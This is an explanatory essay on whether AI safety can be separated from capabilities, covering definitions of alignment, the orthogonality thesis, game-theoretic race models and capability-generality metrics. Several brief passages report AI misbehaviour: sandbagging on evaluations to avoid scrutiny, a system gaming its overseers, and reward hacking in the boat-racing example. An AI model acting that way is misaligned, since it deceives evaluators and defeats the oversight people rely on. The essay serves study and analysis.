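# Can AI safety be separated from AI capabilities research?

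## What do "safety" and "capabilities" mean, and in what senses could they be separate?

AI safety research aims to reduce the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) systems cause. AI capabilities research aims to make those systems do more things and do them better. Many companies do both, often on the same models, and researchers disagree over whether the two are separate activities. Some treat safety as separate work that competes with performance for time and money. Others think the two are hard to separate, because safety methods improve products and safety researchers need capable models to study. The distinction matters to funders who want to pay for safety without speeding up AI development, and to anyone judging how safe a particular system is.

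The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about words. People can mean different things by "safety", "capabilities" and "separable".

### The terms

*Capability* is how well an AI system performs the tasks people give it. A program that translates a German lease into correct English is more capable than one that mixes up the landlord and the tenant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), which surveys the science with guidance from more than 100 experts, ties capabilities to specific conditions. A program that translates leases well may still fail on a handwritten letter in dialect.

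*General capabilities* are a model's broad ability, which raises its scores on many unrelated tasks at once. The idea had little use while each model did one job. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023), a history of the field, describes how earlier language models did a single task, such as translation, and did badly at others. OpenAI's GPT-3 could add numbers, summarise, answer questions and write poems, depending only on the user's text. Chatbot users see general capabilities when a new version is better at recipes, tax questions and spreadsheets.

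A system's *safety* is how unlikely it is, as built and used, to cause serious harm. The definition includes use because the same medical chatbot is safer in a pharmacy, where someone checks each dose, than on the phone of a patient who acts on its advice alone. Bengio and colleagues count harm from both malfunctions and malicious use. Because malfunctions count, making a system more capable can also make it safer, as when a medical chatbot is improved so that it no longer invents doses.

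*AI safety*, as the name of a field, refers to the people, institutions and research devoted to reducing harm from AI systems. For example, a researcher who tests a chatbot before release to see whether it encourages users' delusions is doing AI safety.

*Alignment* is the degree to which a system pursues what its developers or users intend. Suppose a customer asks a travel assistant for the cheapest flight, and the assistant books a more expensive one because the seller pays commission. The assistant is capable but misaligned with the customer. It may still be fully aligned with the firm that built it. Bengio and colleagues leave open whose intentions count.

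Authors also differ over what kind of thing alignment is. Bengio and colleagues treat it as a propensity, meaning how a system tends to use its capabilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for the activity of making or changing an AI system until it meets the intended behaviour, goals and values. The researcher Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, applies it only to a system's motives. He compares an aligned system to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what an employer wants, but who can still misunderstand an instruction or fail to see that an action has a bad side effect.

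An aligned system can do harm through ignorance, and a pocket calculator is safe even though it has no motives. *Safe AI and Moral AI* similarly treats safety, meaning not unduly harming or endangering people, as conceptually independent of whether an AI system behaves morally.

More knowledge would reduce the accidents Christiano's assistant causes, but it wouldn't change the assistant's motives, which were already good. The same knowledge would let an assistant who means harm do more of it. Safety therefore depends partly on capability, but whether more capability helps or hurts depends largely on alignment. This makes capability easier to separate from alignment than from safety.

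Even the easier distinction is sometimes unclear. A system may learn the wrong idea of what its user wants and pursue it very skilfully. One observer could call the system well-meaning but mistaken and another could call it misaligned, because its behaviour would fit either description.

### Four claims about separability

Someone who says that safety can be separated from capabilities may be making any of four claims.

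| Separable as | The claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | "Safe" and "capable" mean different things, and a system can be one without the other | An argument that enough capability always brings safety with it |
| Causes | Work on one does not advance the other | A safety method that also makes models more able or more widely useful |
| Measurements | A test can score one without also scoring the other | Safety scores that rise and fall with general capabilities |
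| Institutions | Different people and organisations can pursue them | Safety work that needs models or data that only the developers of AI have |

A car shows how one claim can hold while another fails. Brakes and engines are different things. A mechanic can measure stopping distance without measuring horsepower, and one firm can make the brakes while another makes the engine. Yet better brakes let a driver go faster. Suppose a driver on a winding road can see 50 metres ahead and wants to be able to stop within that distance. Leaving reaction time aside, the highest safe speed is

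$$v = \sqrt{2ad}$$

where *a* is the deceleration that the brakes deliver and *d* is the distance. Brakes that deliver 5 metres per second squared allow about 80 kilometres an hour. Brakes that deliver 7 allow about 95, with the same engine. Brakes and engines are separable as concepts, as measurements and as institutions, and they are not separable as causes.

The car comparison also shows that the causal claim is ambiguous. Better brakes let a driver use more of the engine's power without adding any. A safety method can similarly lead people to trust an AI system with more tasks without improving its abilities, or it can improve the abilities themselves. Showing that a safety method increases use therefore does not establish that it increases capability, though wider use still matters because the revenue can pay for larger models.

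Casper and colleagues take this kind of mixed position, though they do not put it in these terms. Their agenda for safety research has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba. They limit its scope to research that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful", which presupposes that the two are different concepts. They also make a claim about institutions, that companies and nations competing over capabilities can often cooperate on safety, as the aircraft makers Boeing and Airbus do. But they call doubts about reliability and security a leading obstacle to the adoption of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little human oversight. They expect progress in resolving those doubts to help innovation as well as safety, and therefore reject causal separability, at least where the use of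 AI is concerned.

Casper and colleagues claim only that "certain" safety advances confer little competitive edge. They need the qualification because, if more reliable agents sell better, a company has a commercial reason to keep its reliability research to itself.

A measurement may not separate two concepts even when the concepts themselves are clear. A car's lap time, for example, depends on both its brakes and its engine, so a faster lap doesn't show which one improved. Bengio and colleagues describe a further complication in AI called *sandbagging*, in which a model performs below its real capabilities on an evaluation, potentially to avoid further scrutiny or restrictions. A sandbagging model's capability score therefore depends partly on its alignment.

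### Where the idea of separation came from

In the field's early days, building advanced AI and making it safe were one project. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. MIRI says its original goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives a milder version from the institute's tax forms for 2000 to 2006, where the stated mission was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's term for a system that is benevolent and on the whole benefits humanity. On both accounts, the founders meant to build the system themselves.

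Yudkowsky then came to see aligning such a system with human values as a problem in its own right, and the institute moved most of its research there. MIRI dates this shift to between 2000 and 2003, while Burden and colleagues find the date unclear. MIRI now wants all AI development to stop until someone solves the alignment problem. That demand assumes a good deal of causal separability, because alignment research would have to succeed while capabilities stand still.

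The idea of separating safety from capabilities has its root in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. On a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, almost every point would represent a possible agent. For example, an agent could be superb at planning and want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from means to ends, and the thesis depends on this narrow sense.

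Bostrom argues that an agent could be extremely intelligent and still not give up a pointless goal such as counting sand. He first draws on David Hume's theory of motivation, which holds that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, insight alone cannot change an agent's goals. But Bostrom's argument does not depend on Hume. Even if some beliefs can motivate action on their own, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs.

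Bostrom also borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he never minds pain on future Tuesdays, so he always prefers agony on a Tuesday to a slight ache on any other day. Parfit considered such preferences irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, since the man could still be very good at getting what he wants. He applies the same reasoning to morality. Even if there are moral facts that any fully rational being would act on, an agent could be unable to grasp them and still be very good at achieving its goals.

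Bostrom admits exceptions in extreme cases. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis makes a good case that capability and alignment are different concepts, but it does not establish the other three claims. Bostrom notes that a combination of goal and intelligence can be logically possible without being easy to build, and he thinks a system with a simple goal would be easier to create than one with human-like values. Whether work on intelligence helps or hinders work on goals, and by how much, is an engineering question.

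Ben Garfinkel, as Burden and colleagues report, argues that understanding what an operator intends is part of what people ordinarily call intelligence, so developers are less likely to learn how to build highly intelligent systems while remaining unable to align them. Burden and colleagues grant this, but add that alignment research is proving harder than capabilities research, so the field may still run out of time. Understanding is also only one condition for alignment. A fraudster may understand a victim's wishes perfectly and still act against them, so developers must also get a system that understands its operator's intentions to act on them.

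The institutional separation did not last in its early form. From 2012 onwards, deep learning, the training of large many-layered neural networks, produced rapid progress and drew money and talent into AI. According to Burden and colleagues, technology companies that were advancing AI then took up safety and alignment research too. OpenAI, for instance, built Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks with hazards to avoid, on which standard learning algorithms typically failed. Whereas the Singularity Institute had turned from building AI to studying its dangers, safety teams inside companies studied the dangers while their colleagues went on building. The products of capabilities research also became tools for safety research. By 2026, according to Casper and colleagues, the leading developers were increasingly using AI systems to oversee other AI systems internally, including in safety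 evaluations.

### A definition by aim

The field grew without agreeing on what belonged to it. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, trace how the meaning of "safety" has widened to include less severe harms, such as those to mental wellbeing. The term is also used more narrowly. *Alignment and Safety Part One* observes that "AI safety" is now often shorthand for preventing an existential catastrophe. That narrower meaning fits the published research poorly. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, published by Tech Policy Press, surveyed papers and found that only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with the risk of human extinction, while roughly two-thirds proposed or tested concrete ways to reduce some risk.

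*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) proposes a "Safety Conception", under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. This includes work on biased algorithms, privacy breaches and misinformation, as well as work on terrorism or on AI systems that escape human control. The definition excludes some ethical work, such as research on justice for people whom AI has already harmed or on how AI could help people flourish, because that research has a different aim.

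They reject two narrower definitions of AI safety. The "Catastrophic Conception" restricts the field to catastrophic risks, chiefly from future systems. The "Engineering Conception" treats it as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in engineered systems, estimates their likelihood and manages them. This second definition would exclude philosophical work on alignment and governance proposals such as limits on the computing power that developers may use without a licence.

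They ask which concept it would be best to have, and they argue that a good one should explain why the field's standard projects belong together and help to reduce harm when used. On explanation, they point out that a language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, the text it learned from, so a border between "social" and "catastrophic" harms would divide a single problem. On harm reduction, they compare research communities organised around each definition. They argue that a community that ranks projects purely by how much harm they are expected to prevent will do better than one that first rules out whole classes of projects.

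The explanatory argument is the stronger of the two. The comparison of communities is nearly true by construction, since a group that always picks the most effective project will beat any group that cannot. Real funders have to guess which projects are most effective, and their guesses are worst for harms that have never happened, so a community that reserved some effort for catastrophes might do better than one that trusted its own estimates. In response to a related worry, Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that work on catastrophic risks would keep its priority wherever its merits justified it, but this again assumes that people can recognize those merits.

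They do not discuss how AI safety differs from capabilities research, but their definition implies a difference. It classifies work by its aim, so a project to make models bigger and better at everything is not AI safety unless its purpose is to reduce harm. The same technical work can therefore count as safety or not, depending on why someone does it. Suppose two engineers each train a model to follow instructions more accurately, using the same data and code. One wants to prevent harmful mistakes and the other wants to sell more subscriptions. By this definition, only the first is doing AI safety, even though the two models are identical.

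Harding and Kirk-Giannini use a similar case against the Catastrophic Conception. They note that two papers could report much the same experiments, yet only the one that linked its results to future systems would count as safety research, which they call gatekeeping. Their own definition has a milder form of the same problem, because identical experiments can still be classified differently depending on the researchers' purposes. They soften it by allowing a project to belong to several disciplines at once, so the first engineer's work can be both safety and capabilities research. Their definition therefore separates the two concepts but leaves open how much a given safety project adds to capabilities.

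## Why did Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Dafoe treat safety as a cost that a race can cut?

Two works from 2018 describe safety as something that AI developers might skimp on to win a race. Both were mainly about politics, in particular how competition between companies or countries affects caution, rather than the border between safety and capabilities research. Testing a system and fixing its faults takes time and money. If whoever finishes first collects most of the reward, while an accident hurts everyone, a developer has a reason to take less care than everybody else would like. The *safety-performance trade-off* is the performance, time or money that a developer gives up to make a system safer.

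### Race talk and actual races

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, worried about both a real race to build AI and the growing habit of describing AI development as a race. People had begun to use this language for AI in general, not only for weapons. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought this partly reflected real changes. Industry research groups were competing for a small pool of talented researchers, and states such as China had announced that they meant to lead the world in AI.

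The risks they list include an incentive to cut corners on safety and governance, and a greater chance of conflict. They ask what researchers can do about these risks and look for other ways to describe the rush towards powerful AI that would encourage collaboration and responsible progress. According to CSER, the Cambridge research centre that Ó hÉigeartaigh ran, the paper shared a best-paper award sponsored by the Partnership on AI, an organisation of the leading AI firms.

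Talk of an AI race can start one. Suppose a minister hears that a rival country is racing and halves the time for safety reviews at home. The rival's government notices and does the same. Both countries are now racing, though neither was before. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that essays from a later Cambridge project make this point, arguing that the framing's accuracy matters less than its power to fulfil itself. An article in Lawfare adds that people who think in terms of a race treat every policy choice as a zero-sum sprint and skip the cost-benefit analysis that other technologies receive.

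If talking about an AI race helps to cause one, changing how people talk is an easy remedy. It would probably do little where the competition is already real, because a laboratory that fears losing its best researchers to a competitor will still fear that, whatever people call the situation.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument requires only that some safety work takes more time than it saves, not that safety and capabilities are separate fields. A builder who lays a wooden floor before the concrete underneath has dried can hand over the house weeks early. The house is worse for it, yet drying concrete is part of building a house, not a separate trade. Similarly, an AI company could save time by skipping some safety work even if most safety work also made its products better. Anyone who cites the paper for the view that the two are distinct activities is therefore adding to its argument.

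Other readers have used Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper for its actual subject. For instance, an essay published by the AI Now Institute draws on it to criticise the "winner takes all mentality" of governments that tie national power to AI.

### Dafoe's separate field

The political scientist Allan Dafoe comes closer to calling safety a separate activity. His *AI Governance* (2018) is a research agenda on how institutions should handle advanced AI. In a footnote in its section on safety, he defines AI safety as a "distinct, specialized field" concerned with the technical side of building safe and beneficial AI.

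In the next sentence of the footnote, Dafoe proposes that safety and governance can serve as two categories that do not overlap and together cover all the work needed to build beneficial AI. Safety deals with how people build AI, and governance with the institutions in which they build and use it. He therefore separates technical work from institutional work, but does not separate safety from capabilities research. He names DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain among the organisations doing safety work, and all three were also building more capable systems.

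His account of accidents also ties safety to capability, since some happen because a system is "too dumb". Small, deliberate changes to an image can fool a classifier. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned to make offensive statements from Twitter users. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs made 20,000 erroneous trades and briefly wiped about a trillion dollars off US financial markets, until automatic safety mechanisms stopped them.

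Dafoe expects more advanced systems to avoid some of these failures but to have new accidents from being "too clever", where a powerful search finds a solution that the designers did not intend. An AI trained on a boat-racing game collected its reward by driving in circles. An evolutionary algorithm meant to produce an oscillating circuit instead produced a radio receiver that picked up waves from nearby computers. A tic-tac-toe program learned to beat its opponents by making them run out of memory.

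The labels are a little too neat. The boat-racing system was clever at finding reward but lacked any understanding of a race's purpose, so it was arguably too dumb as well. Still, the examples support Dafoe's main point that added capability removes some accidents and makes others possible.

Dafoe then borrows from economics the idea of a production function, which describes how much output a producer gets from given inputs, such as how many loaves a bakery gets from its flour, ovens and bakers. He asks for a *safety production function*, which would describe how much safety developers get from various inputs. The inputs he considers plausible are computing power, money, talent, time for evaluation, limits on what the system can physically do, norms that encourage people to report risks, and the speed, generality or capability of the system they deploy.

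On Dafoe's account, a system's safety depends partly on its capability. Two laboratories could spend the same money and time on testing and still end up with systems that differ in safety because one is more capable. Dafoe does not say whether capability raises or lowers safety, but he counts limiting a system's capabilities as one way to make it safer, for instance by confining it or by building one that only answers questions. In terms of the four claims about separability, he describes a distinct field but denies, or at least does not assume, that the causes are separate.

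One of Dafoe's examples shows a developer giving up performance for safety. After Google's photo service labelled pictures of black people as "gorillas", Google removed "gorilla" and similar categories from the service. This prevented the insulting mistake, but it also meant the service could no longer label actual gorillas. Dafoe calls this a local patch that will not generalise. He would prefer methods that keep working as systems grow more powerful.

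According to Dafoe, how much a race endangers safety depends on how much performance a developer loses for each gain in safety, and on how strongly money or power responds to performance. If a slightly better system earns only slightly more, developers can give up some performance for safety. They can't if a slight lead wins nearly everything, and governments may then need to take extreme steps.

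He groups opinions about the cost of safety into three cases:

- In the *easy* case, developers can reliably prevent catastrophes for 1 to 10% of the cost of developing the system. For a system that costs a billion dollars, that is 10 to 100 million.
- In the *medium* case, safety costs 10 to 100% of the development cost, in money, time or whatever measure is most appropriate.
- In the *hard or near impossible* case, it costs more than 100%, perhaps much more. Dafoe compares this to building a spacecraft for a moon landing without ever having made a test launch.

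People who expect the medium case can disagree about the outcome. Some think companies already have good enough reasons to be careful, as bridge builders do. Others expect the incentives to improve after a few accidents have led to lawsuits and regulation. Dafoe notes that this requires recoverable accidents to come before any unrecoverable ones. A third group expects the world to muddle through, as it has with nuclear weapons. Pessimists think profit, power and overconfidence will make developers less patient than they need to be. Dafoe finds pessimism most plausible if reckless development gives no warning and if a moderate amount of extra time makes a large difference, as when two years of work on the finished system would solve a problem that is almost impossible to solve otherwise.

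Dafoe uses these percentages to sort opinions and does not present them as measurements. They would also be hard to measure, and a single percentage means less the more safety and capabilities work overlap. For example, a month spent on getting a model to follow instructions serves both purposes. An AI company could fall in the medium case if it counted the whole month as safety, and in the easy case if it counted none of it.

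Dafoe also asks whether it would be possible "to separate a machine's objectives from its capabilities". He reasons that if inspectors could see a system's goals without seeing how it works, non-experts could judge whether those goals were acceptable. Countries or companies could also check each other's compliance with an agreement while revealing fewer technical secrets.

Dafoe may have in mind something like a traditional chess program, which has a rule for scoring positions and a separate procedure for searching through moves. Its owner could publish the rule and keep the search secret. A neural network that learned both together may have no separate rule to publish. Under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which Dafoe lists among the field's insights, any goal can go with any level of intelligence. Even if this is true, people may not be able to find the goal inside a particular machine.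 Dafoe warns that an intelligent system might model and game the people overseeing it, and he leaves the question open.

### The model behind the argument

Dafoe claims that racing makes misaligned AI more dangerous, and he cites a short piece of game theory in support. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. They thank Ó hÉigeartaigh for helpful discussions.

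Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*. In this model, *c* measures how good the team is at building AI, and does not measure how well the finished system performs. Each team also chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is

$$c - s$$

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI then works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

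Suppose a strong, fairly careful team has *c* = 0.9 and chooses *s* = 0.5, so it scores 0.4. A weaker, reckless team has *c* = 0.6 and chooses *s* = 0.1, so it scores 0.5 and wins, with a 0.9 chance of disaster. If the stronger team had won with *s* = 0.5, the chance would have been 0.5.

To predict what teams will choose, Armstrong and colleagues assign values to the possible outcomes. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between the teams. If *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

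The calculation is easiest when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All *n* teams then choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, because its own AI would succeed with probability *s* and a rival's success is worth *e* less. The gain is therefore *εse*/*µ*. The loss is the extra risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which comes to *ε*/*n*. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

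$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this formula gives more than 1, the teams choose total safety. With two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) and *µ* = 1, both choose *s* = 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the risk is 80%, because each team wins less often and loses less by being reckless.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the larger risks. If everyone knows everything, only the gap between the best two teams matters. The leader chooses a safety level equal to the gap divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, because at that level the runner-up no longer gains by cutting its own safety further. With *e* = 1 and a gap of 0.3, the leader wins and runs a 70% risk of disaster. Their formulas give these average risks:

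| Teams | *µ* | *e* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A higher *µ* makes the race safer because teams then differ more in skill and gain less by skimping on precautions. Less enmity between teams also makes it safer. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know how their skills compare, because a team then can't tell whether skimping would win it the race or only make its own victory more dangerous.

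Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend steering research towards approaches that reward recklessness less, building trust between teams, and encouraging teams to merge. The model is useful for working out whether a change raises or lowers the risk, but its percentages are not forecasts, since nobody can say what *µ* is for a real AI company.

### What the subtraction assumes

Defining competitiveness as *c* − *s* builds in most of the assumptions that matter for separability. Each unit of safety reduces competitiveness by exactly one unit. Each team's capability is fixed in advance, so safety work cannot raise it. The risk of disaster depends on *s* alone, so an AI from a brilliant team is exactly as dangerous as one from a mediocre team if both have *s* = 0.5. This separates safety from capability much more cleanly than Dafoe does, because he treats the capability of the deployed system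 as an input to safety.

It is easy to see what changes if safety work also raises *c*. Armstrong and colleagues do not include this, but suppose that every unit of safety adds *k* units of capability. The score becomes

$$c + ks - s = c - (1-k)s$$

If *k* is 0.5 in the example above, safety work restores half of what it takes away from a team's score. The careful team now beats the reckless one by 0.65 to 0.55, and the risk of disaster falls from 90% to 50%. Any *k* above 0.25 reverses the result.

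The teams would also choose differently, because cutting safety would gain a team only 1 − *k* times as much as before. The equilibrium with no information would become *s* = *µ*/((1 − *k*)*en*). For two bitter rivals and *µ* = 1, safety rises from 0.5 to 0.67 when *k* is 0.25, and reaches 1 when *k* is 0.5. So the race can stop being dangerous even if safety work recovers only part of the capability it takes away. If *k* were above 1, there would be no trade-off, and the most competitive team would also be the most careful.

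That is too optimistic, because a single *k* treats all safety work alike. Stopping a coding assistant from deleting its users' files probably pays for itself in sales, but holding back a finished model for six months while outsiders test it probably does not. A company under pressure would keep the profitable work and drop the rest. Even if safety and capabilities overlap a great deal on average, a race could still remove the precautions that no customer pays for, so Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's worry about corner-cutting would still apply.

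The extended formula also leaves out any danger from capability itself. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, put that in. In their model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance (*X_p*) and safety (*X_s*). Performance and safety are then

$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha} p^{-\theta}$$

Here *s* is the odds that the developer avoids a disaster, so *s* = 9 means a nine-in-ten chance. *A* and *B* are constants, and *α* and *β* describe how much extra computing power helps. The exponent *θ* describes how performance affects safety. A better-performing system is harder to make safe if *θ* is positive and easier if it is negative, and performance makes no difference if *θ* is zero. Jensen and colleagues connect a high *θ* with a large "safety tax", Paul Christiano's term for the extra cost of an aligned system over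 an equivalent unaligned one.

Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, and a developer doubles its spending on both performance and safety. The odds of avoiding disaster rise by about 19% if *θ* is 0.5, but fall by about 29% if *θ* is 2. In the second case, a 90% chance of avoiding disaster drops to about 86%. A developer can therefore spend the same share of its budget on safety and still build increasingly dangerous systems.

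Jensen and colleagues find that, among identical developers, a policy that makes computing power more expensive increases safety only if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*, and otherwise reduces it. A large enough subsidy to one developer makes the race very safe, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can spend freely on precautions, but a small subsidy may only make the race closer.

Nobody has measured *θ* for advanced AI. Jensen and colleagues think a significant trade-off is probably more likely, but they give self-driving cars as a possible exception, since few people will buy a car that crashes, even if it otherwise drives well. Even with self-driving cars, whether there is a trade-off depends on the decision. A manufacturer faces one when it decides where a finished car may drive itself, because allowing city streets as well as motorways makes the car more useful but harder to keep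 safe.

Reducing what developers give up for safety does not guarantee safer systems either. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, an interactive version of later work by Dafoe and others, asks whether breakthroughs in safety research will always lead to safer systems. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* answers that technical safety research alone may not be enough, partly because developers may respond to better precautions by taking more risk. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that capability research can also help safety, because a company whose model is already very useful may be willing to give up some of that usefulness for safety. Redwood Research also warns that the tradeoff model fits some situations badly, because the loss of usefulness may be only a small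 part of what determines whether a precaution is politically possible.

### Luck, and how later modellers use these authors

In Armstrong and colleagues' model the team with the highest score always wins, even if its lead is tiny. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this for a race between two states. They keep the subtraction, with each state's performance equal to its capability minus its safety, but performance now only improves the odds of winning. The strength of the effect depends on a number *m*, which they call *decisiveness*. If the two states' performance levels are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

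$$\frac{e^{mk_1}}{e^{mk_1} + e^{mk_2}}$$

where *e* is now the mathematical constant and no longer enmity. In the earlier example, the careful team scored 0.4 and the reckless one 0.5. With *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss. With *m* = 5 the careful team wins 38% of the time, and with *m* = 20 only 12%. As *m* grows without limit, its chance goes to zero and the original model returns.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small lead matters more and states therefore gain more by cutting safety. They also qualify the finding about information, since openness can start a race to the bottom between states that discover they are close, but can also show a state that it is too far behind to gain from cutting corners. In one of their simulations, with strong enmity, openness is more dangerous only when *m* is above about 6. They expect decisiveness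 to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, and low when researchers are still searching for something that works.

They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results in physics journals. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and the US government then increased its spending until the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of US GDP in 1944. The government went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. His team had calculated that this was improbable, but the worry remained until the test was over.

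The story fits the model, but it would also fit other explanations. The United States entered the war in December 1941, so enmity rose at about the same time as decisiveness, and we can't tell from this case which of them made the government less cautious. Emery-Xu and colleagues also use the race for long-range missiles as an example. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. This is good evidence that a country will hurry if it believes it is behind. It is weaker evidence about safety, because Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how fast the programme grew but don't identify any precautions that it dropped.

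In an August 2023 manuscript of the same article, Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it is restrictive to assume that the cost of safety is linear and that states know what their safety research will achieve. A risk-averse state that was unsure of the result would invest less in safety, which would make the race more dangerous.

They cite Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh for the possibility that technology races create substantial global risks, and Dafoe for the idea that advanced AI is a powerful and risky military technology. They cite neither for the claim that safety and capabilities are separate fields. For the trade-off itself, they cite a 2021 working paper that Dafoe wrote with Robert Trager and others. They do not cite John Burden and José Hernández-Orallo, who in 2020 divided the sources of AI risk into capability, generality and control.

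## How did Burden and Hernández-Orallo split AI risk into capability, generality and control?

Writers on advanced AI often describe a system by a single "level" of intelligence. Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, object that this level combines three quantities that may affect risk differently: how well a system performs, how evenly it performs, and how much control it has.

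One of Burden and Hernández-Orallo's criticisms is that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis leaves open how a higher level of intelligence changes the hazards. People assume that some risks grow with intelligence, but nobody has described that level much beyond calling it superhuman. Burden and Hernández-Orallo acknowledge that describing intelligent behaviour more richly is a major unsolved problem. But describing intelligence as a single level leaves out some obvious possibilities. A system can be very capable but narrow, like a chess engine, or very general but with little control over its surroundings, like a chatbot with no access to email, files or the web.

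### The agent characteristic curve

To separate the quantities, Burden and Hernández-Orallo borrow from item response theory, a statistical method for scoring tests. Test designers use it to draw a curve for each question, showing how likely people of different abilities are to answer correctly. An *agent characteristic curve* instead shows how likely one test-taker is to answer correctly as the difficulty of the questions varies.

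An evaluator rates every task by difficulty and calculates the agent's success rate at each difficulty. Plotting success rate against difficulty gives a curve that normally falls as tasks get harder. *Capability* is the area under the curve, and *generality* is how steeply it falls.

Suppose two translation programs take a test with five levels of difficulty, from road signs to legal contracts:

| Success rate at difficulty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Area |
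|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Second program | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3 |

Both programs have a capability of 3. The first translates everything up to level 3 and nothing harder, so its curve drops vertically at that level and its generality is as high as possible. The second has a flat curve. Perhaps it covers the vocabulary of some subjects but not others, so it can translate a difficult medical paper but not a football score.

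A sudden drop counts as a sign of generality because the comparison is between curves that cover the same area. Of two such curves, the one with the sharper drop must stay high for longer before it falls, so that agent leaves fewer easy tasks unsolved.

The area also has an advantage over a plain average, because adding tasks that are too hard for a program doesn't lower it. If the test gained five harder levels that neither program could manage, both averages would fall from 0.6 to 0.3, but both areas would stay at 3. Burden and Hernández-Orallo show a real curve for a program that learned by trial and error, with an average of 0.28 and a capability of 3.32. Adding thousands of impossible tasks would push that average towards zero without changing the capability. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) uses the same curve to argue that two systems with equal averages are not equivalent if one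 fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest.

Steepness is awkward to measure on real data, because real curves are often jagged. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, therefore replaced it. If *ψ*(*h*) is the success rate at difficulty *h*, their capability Ψ and *spread* *S* are

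$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh, \qquad S = \sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh - \Psi^2}$$

and generality is 1/*S*. The second integral weights each success by its difficulty. For a given capability, an agent that collects its successes on hard tasks while missing easy ones therefore has a larger spread. If each level in the example is one unit wide, starting from zero, the first program has a spread of 0 and infinite generality. The second has a spread of √6, or about 2.45, and a generality of about 0.41. A program that failed the two easiest levels and passed the three hardest would have the same capability again, but a spread of about 3.46, the worst possible.

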